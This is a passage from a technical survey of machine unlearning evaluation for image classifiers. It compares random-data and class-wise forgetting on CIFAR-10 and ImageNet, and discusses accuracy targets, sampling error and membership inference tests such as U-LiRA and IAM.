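In random-data forgetting, the model keeps all its classes and should lose only what it learned from particular images. The experimenter fixes a size $m$ and draws the forget set from the $n$ training examples so that every set of $m$ examples has the same chance:

$$\Pr[F = S] = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{m}} \qquad \text{for every } S \subset D \text{ with } |S| = m .$$

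The points are chosen without regard to label, so 5,000 images drawn from CIFAR-10 will include about 500 of each class, with a standard deviation of about 20.

The number of points to forget varies between papers. Jia and colleagues used 10% of the training set, which is still common, for example in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026). Shamsian and colleagues draw 5,000 images, which is 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set but less than half a percent of ImageNet's. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes only 500 points, because deletion requests usually concern small batches.

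Cotogni and colleagues call splitting the test set superfluous for random-data forgetting, because the model should still recognise every class. Test accuracy therefore covers all test images and needs none of the corrections that class-wise forgetting requires.

### Why test accuracy is the target

Cotogni and colleagues treat a properly forgotten image as one the model has never trained on, so accuracy on the forget set should match accuracy on the test set. To see why, write $a(\theta)$ for the probability that a model $\theta$ correctly classifies a new image from the source that supplied the training and test images. The retrained model $\theta_R$ trained on neither the forget set $F$ nor the test set $T$. Chance alone decided which training images went into $F$, so for this model both sets are random samples of new images, and

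$$\mathbb{E}[A_F(\theta_R)] = \mathbb{E}[A_T(\theta_R)] = a(\theta_R) ,$$

where $A_F$ and $A_T$ are its accuracies on the two sets. This holds for any network and any way of training it.

It doesn't yet give a usable target, because nobody knows $a(\theta_R)$ without retraining. Both teams therefore use the original model's test accuracy, which they can measure before unlearning starts. This also assumes that training without $F$ hardly changes how well the model performs. Shamsian and colleagues add that a common target is practical because one can compare methods on test accuracy alone if they all end at the same unlearn accuracy.

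They retrained a CIFAR-10 model once with all the remaining training images and once with only 5,000 of them. The results, in percent, make it possible to check the equation and the substitution separately:

| Images used for retraining | Retrained model, forget set | Retrained model, test set | Original model, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 82.09 | 82.60 | 81.97 |
| 5,000 | 60.43 | 61.04 | 81.97 |

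When the model is retrained on 45,000 images, its accuracy on the forget set is half a point below its test accuracy and 0.12 points above the original model's test accuracy. Retraining on 5,000 images gives a much worse model, but its forget-set and test accuracies still agree to within about 0.6 points. The original model's test accuracy would have overestimated this model's forget-set accuracy by more than 21 points. It is a safe substitute only when the retrained model has nearly as much data as the original.

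A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set can differ from its test accuracy if the forget set isn't drawn at random. Patients who withdraw their records from a hospital's prediction model may be younger or sicker than average, and a model retrained without their records might do better or worse on them than on the test set. Near-copies in the training set can also raise accuracy on the forget set above test accuracy. If two photographs are almost identical and only one is in the forget set, the retrained model will probably recognise it from the other.

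### How much there is to measure

On CIFAR-10, the original model classifies 96.38% of the forget set and 81.97% of the test set correctly. Measured by accuracy, random-data forgetting means closing this gap of 14.4 points. Of the 5,000 forget images, the original model gets about 4,820 right and a retrained model would get about 4,100 right, so unlearning should turn about 720 correct answers into wrong ones. The other 4,100 answers should stay correct, and accuracy doesn't show whether the model still remembers those images.

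A smaller gap leaves less room to measure unlearning. On ImageNet, Shamsian and colleagues' ResNet-18 has a gap of 9.3 points (79.04% against 69.76%), and their vision transformer has a gap of 13.2 points (94.26% against 81.06%). They accept any unlearn accuracy up to 0.5 points above test accuracy, so a model with a gap of less than 0.5 points would meet their target before unlearning began.

The gap also limits tests that use more than accuracy. Wang and colleagues retrained models without 500 random examples, then tried to identify the missing examples from each model's outputs. They report the *AUC*, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen retained example above a randomly chosen removed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. All their original models had nearly 100% training accuracy, so the gap is roughly 100 minus test accuracy. Purchase, in the last row, is a tabular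 dataset of shoppers' purchases, and CINIC-10 is CIFAR-10 enlarged with ImageNet pictures.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, % | Approximate gap, points | AUC of their best test, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72 | 28 | 90.9 |
| CINIC-10 | 86 | 14 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 6 | 67.1 |
| Purchase | 95 | 5 | 60.5 |

These models had never trained on the removed examples, so their forgetting was perfect. Yet on CIFAR-10 the test ranked the removed image above the retained one about a third of the time. On a well-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, remembered and forgotten images look alike in most cases, so an unlearning method can pass a test because there was little to detect.

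### Sampling error in the target

A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set also depends on which images the draw happened to pick. Shamsian and colleagues don't calculate how large this effect is. The estimates that follow are not from their paper but from the standard formula for a proportion. If a model classifies new images correctly with probability $a$, its accuracy on $m$ of them has a standard error of

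$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{5000}} \approx 0.0054 ,$$

or 0.54 percentage points. The tolerance of 0.5 points is slightly smaller than that. Suppose that the retrained model's true accuracy is exactly equal to the target, and ignore the noise in the test set. Its accuracy on the forget set will then be more than 0.5 points too high with probability $\Pr[Z > 0.5/0.543] \approx 0.18$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A correctly retrained model would miss the target in about 18% of draws.

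The test set is also a sample, and its 10,000 images add a standard error of 0.38 points to the target, which raises the failure rate to about 23%. If we again ignore the noise in the test set, the rate would be 39% with a forget set of 500 images instead of 5,000. Reducing it to 2.5% would require a forget set of nearly 23,000 images. That is almost half of CIFAR-10's training data, and at that size the original model's test accuracy would no longer be a good stand-in for the retrained model's.

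The retrained model's two accuracies in the CIFAR-10 experiment differ by half a point, which is about one standard error for an average over three draws, so the difference is not a concern.

A researcher running an unlearning method can monitor unlearn accuracy and stop when it reaches the target, whereas a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set depends on which images were drawn. An unlearning method that lands within 0.1 points of the target is therefore closer to it than correct forgetting would usually get, and this extra precision is not evidence of better forgetting. When retraining is feasible, it is better to compare the unlearned and retrained models on the same forget images, because an unusually easy or difficult draw then affects both.

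### What the average can hide

A method could leave the model's near-certain correct answers unchanged on 4,100 of the 5,000 forget images and make it confidently wrong on the other 900. Its unlearn accuracy would be 82%, which matches the target. But it would have forgotten too little about the 4,100 images, which still get the extra confidence that comes from training on them, and too much about the other 900, because a retrained model would rarely be so sure of a wrong answer on them.

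In symbols, let $p_i$ be the probability that a retrained model classifies forget image $i$ correctly, taken over the randomness of training, and let $q_i$ be the same probability for the unlearned model. The accuracy target checks only whether

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i ,$$

while forgetting each image requires $q_i = p_i$ for every $i$, and similar confidence as well. That is a single equation where 5,000 are needed.

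The usual membership inference attack has a related weakness, because it applies one cut-off to all images. It can mistake a clear picture of a ship for training data even if the model never trained on it, and it can miss an odd picture that the model did train on. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call an attack with a single cut-off a population attack. They built a stronger per-example attack that learns a separate rule for each image.

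### Testing one image at a time: U-LiRA

Their attack, U-LiRA, adapts an existing membership attack called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) to unlearning. For one image $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows:

1. Draw a training set that contains the image, train a model on it, and apply the unlearning method to remove the image.
2. Train another model on the same set without the image.
3. For both models, take the probability $p$ of the correct label and record $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale spreads out values close to 1: a probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and one of 0.999 becomes 6.9.
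4. Repeat these steps many times. Fit one normal curve to the values from the unlearned models, with mean $\mu_u$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$, and another to the values from the models that never trained on the image, with $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n^2$.
5. Compute the value $o$ for the model under attack and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$P = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2)} .$$

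If $P$ is above one half, the attacker guesses that the model trained on the image and later unlearned it. Otherwise, the attacker guesses that the model never trained on it. The models from the first four steps, which the attacker builds only for comparison, are called *shadow models*.

After perfect unlearning, the two curves coincide, $P$ is one half for every image, and the attacker is right half the time. The curve for unlearned models is too far to the right if the method has removed too little, and too far to the left if it has removed too much. U-LiRA detects both errors because it only requires the curves to differ.

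The result can also show that a method fails the formal definition of approximate unlearning with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), no attacker can be right more than $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\varepsilon} + \delta$ of the time against a method that satisfies the definition. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit is about 55%. An attack that exceeds this limit disproves the guarantee, but staying below it doesn't prove the guarantee, because a better attack may exist.

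### What U-LiRA found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, so about 128 networks had trained on each image. For every network, they drew 40 forget sets and ran each unlearning method on every set, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these as shadow models and attacked the other half. For each image, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

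Each of their forget sets contained 200 random images from a single class rather than from all classes, a setting from Kurmanji and colleagues that had proved the most difficult for attackers. The networks were also less accurate than usual, with 73% test accuracy, because they trained on half the data and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). A larger gap between training and test accuracy makes any membership attack easier, so the exact figures may not apply to a standard CIFAR-10 classifier.

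For comparison, they used the strongest population attack they could find. It trains a simple classifier on the model's outputs for half of the forget images and the same number of unseen images, then uses it to tell the remaining forget images from the remaining unseen ones. Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best methods, SCRUB and a method by Jia and colleagues that pushes many parameters towards zero, the population attack fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the population attack were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time.

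This happened even though the population attack had the advantage of learning from the model under attack, while U-LiRA had only the shadow models.

Individual images differed in ways the averages didn't show. Hayes and colleagues computed $P$ for each image before and after unlearning and averaged it over 100 models. Most methods made most forget images harder to identify, but every method made some of them easier to identify than before unlearning. The results were similar when they used SCRUB to unlearn images from two other classes. The risk fell overall, but $P$ stayed far above one half for some images.

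Unlearning can also make images in the retain set more vulnerable to the attack. After NegGrad+, the attack was more successful on nearly 70% of them, and SCRUB and the method of Jia and colleagues raised the risk for more than half. Hayes and colleagues think this happens because many methods train further on the retain set to protect accuracy, which increases memorisation. One person's deletion request may therefore reduce the privacy of people whose pictures stay in the training data. The usual accuracy tables would not show this, because higher confidence on retained images looks like good preservation.

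Chance also plays a large part. For one image, they built 100 models that had unlearned it and that differed only in the order of the training batches. The average $P$ was above 0.9, so the image was usually easy to identify. Yet $P$ was below 0.6 for 20 of the models, and for ten of them the attack guessed wrong. An owner who releases one unlearned model cannot know from the average whether the image is easy to identify from that model.

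### Why no single stopping point suits every image

Most methods use an average over the forget set to decide when to stop. SCRUB, for example, stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on a validation set with the same distribution. By then, unlearning has gone well past the level of a retrained model on some images and has not yet reached it on others.

In a second experiment, which shows the effect over time, Hayes and colleagues trained a language model on a hundred random strings and then tried to remove them by training it further on other data. U-LiRA's accuracy had dropped sharply after two epochs, but it rose again from the third and was back to its starting level by the tenth, because the model now gave the strings such low probabilities that they stood out. Whether the method appeared to work therefore depended on when training stopped.

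The researchers tried to fix this by stopping separately for each example. At every step, they left out any string whose probability had already dropped to the average for models that had never trained on it. The probabilities of many of these strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a low probability. At the end, U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Random strings have little in common with photographs, but images of the same class also share features, and there is no obvious way to lower a network's confidence in one picture of a dog without changing its confidence in others.

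U-LiRA can also overestimate forgetting. It assumes that the recorded values are normally distributed, but unlearning can produce skewed distributions. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack was right 50.1% of the time, which looked like perfect forgetting. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the normal curves with a flexible estimate of the distributions, it was right 55.6% of the time.

To use U-LiRA, one has to know the training procedure, the unlearning method and the source of the data, and train hundreds of models. One can object that no real attacker would do all this. Hayes and colleagues reply that papers on unlearning rarely specify which attacker they want to defend against, and that a privacy test should then assume a strong one. The reply is convincing for methods meant to honour deletion requests. If the purpose is to remove outdated or mislabelled records, it matters much less whether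 an expert could tell that they were once there.

### Measuring partial forgetting

U-LiRA gives a yes-or-no result for each image. Wang and colleagues argue that approximate unlearning should be measured by degree, since a method may remove half of an image's influence. They define *sample-level unlearning completeness* as how far the unlearned model's response to an example has moved from that of a model fitted to the example towards that of a model that has to generalise to it.

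Their measure, called IAM, needs the original model, which trained on the example, and as few as one shadow model that did not. It converts the probability $p$ of the correct label into a response $r = -\log(-\log p)$, with small corrections that keep the value finite. It then marks out $m$ evenly spaced levels between the two models' responses:

$$r_i = \frac{m-i}{m-1}\, r_{\text{shadow}} + \frac{i-1}{m-1}\, r_{\text{original}} .$$

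For each level it estimates $q_i$, the probability that the unlearned model's response is above a typical response at that level, and combines these into a score that gives more weight to the higher levels:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\, q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i} .$$

A score near 1 means the model still responds to the example as if fitted to it, while a score near 0 means its response reflects only generalisation.

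To test the IAM score, the researchers needed examples with a known degree of forgetting. They took models that had never trained on the data, trained them on it step by step, and saved 20 versions, labelled from 1/20 to 20/20. Using a single shadow model, IAM had a rank correlation with these labels of 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. LiRA reached 0.64 and 0.25 with the same number of shadow models. IAM is clearly better, but a correlation of 0.48 is too low to judge a single CIFAR-10 image reliably. The test also relies on partly trained models, and a model that has partly unlearned something may not behave in the same way.

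The score cannot detect when unlearning pushes the probability of the correct label far below what a retrained model would give. Every $q_i$ is then close to zero and so is the score, so the image is counted as completely forgotten, even though U-LiRA would easily identify it. Wang and colleagues use the term "over-unlearning" for damage to retained examples, not for this failure.

They applied IAM to seven approximate methods only in class-wise forgetting, the task they consider easier. On CIFAR-100, five of the seven still left high scores on the forgotten images. They have not published the same comparison for randomly chosen points, where forgetting is probably harder.

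### Unlearning as a defence

Some researchers have asked whether unlearning can protect people whose data an attacker could otherwise identify. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* describes an experiment where a model's owner removes 20% of its training examples for this purpose, and the researchers use an attack to track the process epoch by epoch. They deliberately overtrained their models, until training accuracy was about 30 points above test accuracy, so that unlearning would have a strong signal to remove.

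On CIFAR-10, the outcome depended heavily on the network. With a simple network, SCRUB left the attack's accuracy on the forget set at about 83% for 20 epochs, then lowered it to nearly 55%. With a ResNet, SCRUB lowered it only from 87.5% to 83.5%. NegGrad reduced it from 82.8% to 77% on the simple network. SFTC, which fine-tunes on the retain set while confusing the model about the forget set, reduced it from 62% to 46%.

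That last figure is below the ideal of 50%, which means the method has gone past the point where forgotten and unseen examples look the same. An attacker who is wrong 54% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 54% of the time.

The researchers argue that protection which works on such overfitted models should work even better on ordinary ones, where the signal is weaker, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. On a set of hospital records where the attack was right only about 55.5% of the time before unlearning, NegGrad raised the attack's accuracy by around 0.6 points. When a model has memorised little, the traces left by unlearning may outweigh the benefit. All these experiments used a population attack with five shadow models, so a per-example attack would probably have found more in every case.

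### What per-example tests cost

Following the U-LiRA procedure literally would take an impractical 1.28 million trainings to test the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, because each image needs 128 repetitions with two trainings in each. Hayes and colleagues needed only 256 trainings because each network served as a shadow model for thousands of images and each unlearning run removed 200 images together.

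The unlearning runs then take the larger share of the compute. At two and a half minutes per run, the time Jia and colleagues measured for one method, 10,240 runs would take one machine almost 18 days. A researcher comparing ten methods has to do this ten times for each dataset. *Attribute-to-Delete* reduces the number of trained networks to 50, with 40 forget sets each, but that still makes 2,000 unlearned models per method and setting. The language-model experiment needed 2,400 models, and was feasible only because Hayes and colleagues trained an existing model further on just 1,300 examples.

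Wang and colleagues regard this as self-defeating, since the point of unlearning is to avoid retraining even once. The objection is weaker in research, where a test has to run once per method rather than once per deletion request, but it still explains why most papers use a population attack. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* uses a typical one, which attacks a CIFAR-10 model with a logistic regression on four inputs: the loss, the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). Such an attack needs only one unlearned model and takes seconds.

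In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the population attack and U-LiRA ranked the unlearning methods similarly. The population attack, which takes less compute, may therefore be enough to compare methods, but it is not enough to support a claim that the forgotten images are now safe.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to the membership attack itself. They prove that unlearned examples occupy different parts of the network's feature space from unseen examples, so an attack can fail to recognise them as training data even though they still differ from new ones. This error always makes unlearning look better than it is. Their alternative estimates the proportion of the forget set's features that match those of unseen examples, with a range of uncertainty. It avoids the computation needed to train an attack and shadow models, but it still gives a single rate for the whole forget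 set, so it doesn't show which of the 5,000 images the model has not forgotten.

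## Why the two tasks rank unlearning methods differently

A method that removes a class cleanly may fail on randomly chosen images, and vice versa. The clearest examples come from Shamsian and colleagues, who ran ten unlearning methods, along with fine-tuning and retraining, on both tasks.

On ImageNet they used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The forget set held either 5,000 random images or all the training images of one class, at most 1,300. In both tasks the methods had only 10,000 retained images to work with, about ten per class and less than 1% of the training data. For most methods the researchers tuned the settings separately for each task. The targets were those described above: the original model's test accuracy (69.76% for the ResNet-18) for random images, and less than 1% for a class. These are some of the ResNet-18 results in percent, averaged over three draws or three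 classes:

| Model | Random images, forget set | Random images, test set | One class, forget set | One class, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | 69.8 | 91.8 | 69.8 |
| OrthoGrad | 70.0 | 67.6 | 0.5 | 67.3 |
| SSD | 76.3 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| SCRUB | 78.9 | 69.5 | 0.5 | 69.4 |
| NegGrad | 69.9 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.8 | 67.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |

SSD reduces accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and loses only 0.6 points of test accuracy, but on random images it ends more than six points above the target. SCRUB does nearly as well on the class but barely forgets the random images. NegGrad does better on random images, where it reaches the target but loses seven points of test accuracy. When it is used to forget a class, the model still recognises 22.5% of that class. On the vision transformer, NegGrad does better on the class task, erasing the class and keeping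 test accuracy at 76.5%, down from 81.1%. When it is used there to forget random images, the model's accuracy falls to 21.1%.

The winners differ on CIFAR-10. With all 45,000 remaining images available, DUCK has the best result on random images, as the first section's table showed. It also reaches 0% accuracy on a forgotten class, but its accuracy on the nine remaining classes is only about 74%, against 82.5% for the retrained model. SCRUB reaches about 81% on those nine classes, but when it forgets random images, its unlearn accuracy and test accuracy both fall to 55%. The size of the retain set therefore can't fully explain the reversals, though it matters a good deal for DUCK. With only 5,000 retained images, DUCK misses the target on random images (86.5% against 82.0%), and after class-wise forgetting its accuracy on the remaining classes is below 40%.

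Shamsian and colleagues give each method a combined score, the average of its loss of test accuracy and its distance from the forgetting target. To measure roughly how much the two tasks disagree, we can rank the ten methods by this score on each task and correlate the two rankings, a calculation that is not in their paper. The correlation is 0.09 for the ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 0.54 for the vision transformer, and 0.67 for CIFAR-10 with 5,000 retained images. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. With ten methods, unrelated rankings produce a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty, so only the CIFAR-10 figure is clearly more than chance.

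The same calculation, applied to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 on both, gives a correlation of 0.79 between the class-wise rankings and −0.20 between the random-data rankings. A method's class-wise rank therefore helps predict how it will do on another dataset, but its random-data rank is little help. This is partly because about half the methods hardly changed the model's behavior on the random ImageNet images, and their scores differ only in the third decimal.

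### What a class has that a random sample lacks

SSD is the easiest case to explain. It measures how important each parameter $\theta_i$ is for a set of images $S$ by averaging squared gradients,

$$I_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \left( \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 ,$$

and shrinks the parameters for which $I_i(F) > \alpha\, I_i(D)$, where $F$ is the forget set, $D$ is the whole training set and $\alpha$ is a threshold. If $F$ is a random sample of $D$, the expected value of $I_i(F)$ is exactly $I_i(D)$. The ratio of the two is then close to 1 for most parameters, and those that stand out do so largely by chance. A class has parameters of its own, for example the weights that produce its logit.

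The thresholds that Shamsian and colleagues chose fit this account. On the vision transformer, the best value of $\alpha$ was 30 for a class and 1.3 for random images. In the class-wise task, SSD changed only parameters that mattered thirty times as much for the forget set as for the training data in general, and unlearn accuracy still fell to 0%. On random images, even with the low threshold, unlearn accuracy fell by only 0.8 points and test accuracy by 0.7. On the ResNet-18, the falls were 2.8 and 2.6 points. SSD had slightly damaged the model's performance on all images, with little difference between the forget set and the test set. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, got a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the model still classified 99.98% of a random forget set correctly after SSD, compared with 95.2% for the retrained model.

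Khalil and colleagues also found that after class-wise forgetting, retrained models assigned the forgotten images to the most similar classes, as in the experiments of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues. A ResNet-18 retrained without CIFAR-10's trucks classified 69% of them as automobiles. When a random 10% of the training set was removed instead, the retrained model still classified 97.4% of the removed trucks correctly. Class-wise unlearning therefore has to move a whole cluster of images, while random-data unlearning should leave nearly every image in its cluster. The share that should move is larger on harder datasets. After random removal from CIFAR-100, a retrained network of another type (VGG-16) classified only half of the removed pictures of men correctly, and labelled 15% as women and 10% as boys.

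*Entanglement* is the usual term for how similarly the model represents the forget set and the retain set. Khalil and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues as finding that unlearning is easier when entanglement is low, and they consider class-wise forgetting the easier task for that reason.

OrthoGrad removes from the forget gradient everything that lies along the gradients of the retained images in the batch. If a class were well separated from the rest throughout the network, much more of the gradient should survive this step for a class than for a random sample. On CIFAR-10, however, Shamsian and colleagues found that 24% of its length survived for a class and 23% for random images, so by this measure a class is about as entangled as a random sample. The measure doesn't distinguish harmful overlap from harmless overlap, since the projection removes both. But the result is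 consistent with the experiments of Gao and colleagues described above, in which changing the last layer was enough to stop a network from recognising a class. The separation that makes the class-wise task easy seems to lie mostly near the output, and no equally simple change to the last layer would make a network misclassify 720 particular images out of 5,000.

### Why fine-tuning erases a class in one study and not in another

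Fine-tuning is a useful test of how hard a task is, because it never uses the forget set. Khalil and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it removed the truck class completely. It came within an average of 0.04 points of the retrained model on four measures (accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and a membership inference attack). The other five methods they tested, including their own, were within 0.02 points. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the class-wise task can't be used to rank the methods under these conditions. When the methods had to forget random images instead, the same six were 0.25 to 0.65 points from the retrained model on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 to 3.4 points from it on CIFAR-100.

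Other researchers report the opposite for the same network and dataset. In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned on all the remaining data, and their model still recognised 60% of the forgotten class. The model in Shamsian and colleagues' experiments recognised 94%.

| Study | Retained images | Epochs | Learning rate | Unlearn accuracy on the class, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
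| Khalil and colleagues | 45,000 | 50 | tuned, starting at 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Di and colleagues | 45,000 | 30 | 0.05 | 60.4 |
| Shamsian and colleagues | 5,000 | 30 | not given | 93.8 |

Training length is a more likely explanation for the middle and last rows than the small retain set, which could account for only the last. An epoch over 5,000 images has a ninth as many steps as an epoch over 45,000, so the model in the last row saw 150,000 images, compared with 2.25 million in a full run of the first. The run in the middle row may also have been shorter than it appears. Di and colleagues report that retraining took 13.96 minutes for 160 epochs and fine-tuning took 1.16 minutes, which is enough for about 13 epochs at the same speed.

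Step size should matter as well. The derivative in the section on class-wise forgetting shows that a retained image lowers the forgotten class's score only in proportion to the probability $p_f$ that the model gives that class. A well-trained model gives trucks almost no probability on a picture of a frog, so small steps barely lower the truck score. Large steps first move the model away from its solution, and it then settles on a new one without trucks. Khalil and colleagues used large steps and shrank them over the run. By their figures, this took 22% of the compute needed for retraining, a smaller saving than fine-tuning is usually assumed to give.

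A further experiment by Shamsian and colleagues fits this explanation. They again had a CIFAR-10 model forget a class, but used a retain set of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. The model initially recognised only 49% of these pictures, so it had more to learn from them, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to 29% instead of 94%. Test accuracy dropped to 64%. The retain set was also larger, which may account for part of the difference.

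None of the three studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so the relative effects of data, training length and step size are still unknown. But experimental settings can clearly produce differences that look like differences between tasks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 5,000 retained images, fine-tuning ended at 71.5% test accuracy in the random task and 82.9% in the class-wise task. Fine-tuning uses only retained images, and these were nearly the same kind of sample in both tasks, so the difference must come mainly from the settings or from when the runs stopped.

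NegGrad's failure on an ImageNet class may have a similar cause. The method processes the forget set in batches, and a class has far fewer images than the 5,000 in the random forget set. With the batch sizes that Shamsian and colleagues chose for the ResNet-18, 30 epochs allow about 1,200 steps on random images but no more than 180 on a class, at the same learning rate. NegGrad did erase the class within the limit on the vision transformer, where they used a learning rate ten times as high. Setting the same number of epochs for both tasks therefore doesn't ensure that a method does the same amount of unlearning on each.

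### Why membership attacks give such different results

Di and colleagues built an unlearning method around a membership inference attack. The method fine-tunes the model on the retain set while adjusting it so that an attacker can't tell forget images from test images. The attacker is a linear classifier trained on the model's outputs for both groups. Di and colleagues also used this kind of attack to evaluate unlearning methods, always testing it on images it had not been trained on.

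On CIFAR-10 models retrained without the forget set, this attack is right 50.7% of the time in random-data forgetting and 99.4% of the time in class-wise forgetting. It succeeds in the class-wise task because the forget set and the test images show different things. If the forget set is all automobiles and the test images come from the other nine classes, the attacker can separate them by noticing that the model responds oddly to automobiles. The attacker is then recognising a class rather than detecting whether the images were in the training data.

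All the methods in the class-wise comparison score between 98% and 100%. Di and colleagues describe this as poor performance by every method, but rightly add that it is expected because the groups differ in content. The score is therefore no use for finding failures. Fine-tuning, which left 60% of the class intact, scores 99.2%, almost the same as the retrained model.

To test membership in the class-wise task, the attacker would have to compare training images of automobiles with new ones. For a retrained model, the two groups should be indistinguishable, as they are in random-data forgetting.

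Comparing the losses directly is more informative than this attack. Di and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's losses on the forget set and its losses on the test set. This is the average amount by which the losses in one set would have to shift to match those in the other. In class-wise forgetting, the distance was 9.6 for the retrained model, 0.9 for fine-tuning and 71 for SCRUB. Fine-tuning had forgotten too little, while SCRUB had made the model far more wrong about the class than a model that had never seen it. SCRUB and the retrained model both had an unlearn accuracy of 0%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between them.

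### Forget sets chosen to be hard

The forget set doesn't have to be a class or a random draw. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched the CIFAR-10 training set for the images that are hardest to unlearn. They gave every training image $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if not, and looked for weights that solve

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

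where $\theta_u(w)$ is the model after unlearning the chosen images, $\ell$ is the loss, and the number of chosen images is fixed. A low loss on these images means that the model still classifies them confidently and correctly after unlearning.

This is difficult because $\theta_u$ depends on $w$. Fan and colleagues avoid differentiating through the unlearning run by using only the sign of each gradient in the unlearning updates. Tiny changes in $w$ don't change the sign, so the part of the derivative that comes through $\theta_u$ is zero, and the derivative for image $i$ reduces to $\ell(\theta_u; z_i) + 2\gamma w_i$. They let the weights take any value between 0 and 1, and alternate about 20 times between unlearning the currently chosen images and shifting weight towards the images on which the unlearned model still has a low loss. At the end they take the images with the largest weights.

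A model retrained without these images classifies every one of them correctly, whether they make up 1% or 20% of the training set. A model retrained without a random forget set classifies about 94% of that set correctly. Removing the chosen images slightly raises test accuracy. They are evidently typical images that the network can classify without having seen them. In a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours, the search picked many blond women, who are easy to classify because blond hair is strongly associated with women in that collection.

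"Hard to unlearn" is therefore a misleading description. Retraining removes these images as thoroughly as any others, but there is almost nothing to remove that accuracy could detect. The concept that helps here is *memorisation*, usually defined as the difference that training on an image makes to the model's chance of classifying it correctly:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid i \text{ left out}] .$$

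For a random forget set, the average of this quantity is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy discussed above. For the images that Fan and colleagues selected, it is almost zero, so the original model's test accuracy would be the wrong target. If 5,000 of these images were unlearned until accuracy on them fell to 94.7%, the model would misclassify about 270 images that a retrained model gets right.

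The methods also rank differently on the selected images. The table gives the average difference from the retrained model, in points, over the same four kinds of measure that Khalil and colleagues use. The forget set is 10% of CIFAR-10. CF-k fine-tunes only the last few layers.

| Method | Random forget set | Selected forget set |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| CF-k | 4.4 | 0.1 |
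| Random labels | 4.4 | 24.9 |
| SCRUB | 9.9 | 0.8 |

SalUn has the smallest difference of all nine methods on random images but falls to sixth on the selected ones, while CF-k rises from sixth to first. CF-k hardly changes the network. That is a failure on random images, where unlearn accuracy stays at 99.98%, but it happens to be correct on the selected ones. SalUn and random labels do badly on the selected images because they train the network on wrong labels for images that a retrained model would classify with confidence. Their large differences come almost entirely from the membership attack, which labels about 97% of these images as non-training data after either method and none after retraining. Fan and colleagues call this a false sense of effectiveness, since a high score on that attack normally counts in a method's favour.

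SCRUB probably ranks last on random images because of a few collapsed runs. Over ten random draws, it misclassified 12.4% of the forget set on average, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. With three draws, the number Shamsian and colleagues used, a method this variable could rank almost anywhere. Their results for SCAR on random ImageNet images vary by nine points from draw to draw, and their results for NegGrad on a class vary by 16.

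### Which task real deletion requests resemble

Class-wise forgetting is a fair model of a request only when the unwanted data make up a whole class, as in the face-recognition and moderation examples above. Most of the cases that researchers cite as motivation don't meet this condition. Shamsian and colleagues mention LAION-5B, a huge image collection that its owners withdrew for a time after child abuse material was found in it. Such images are related, but no label in the training data identifies them.

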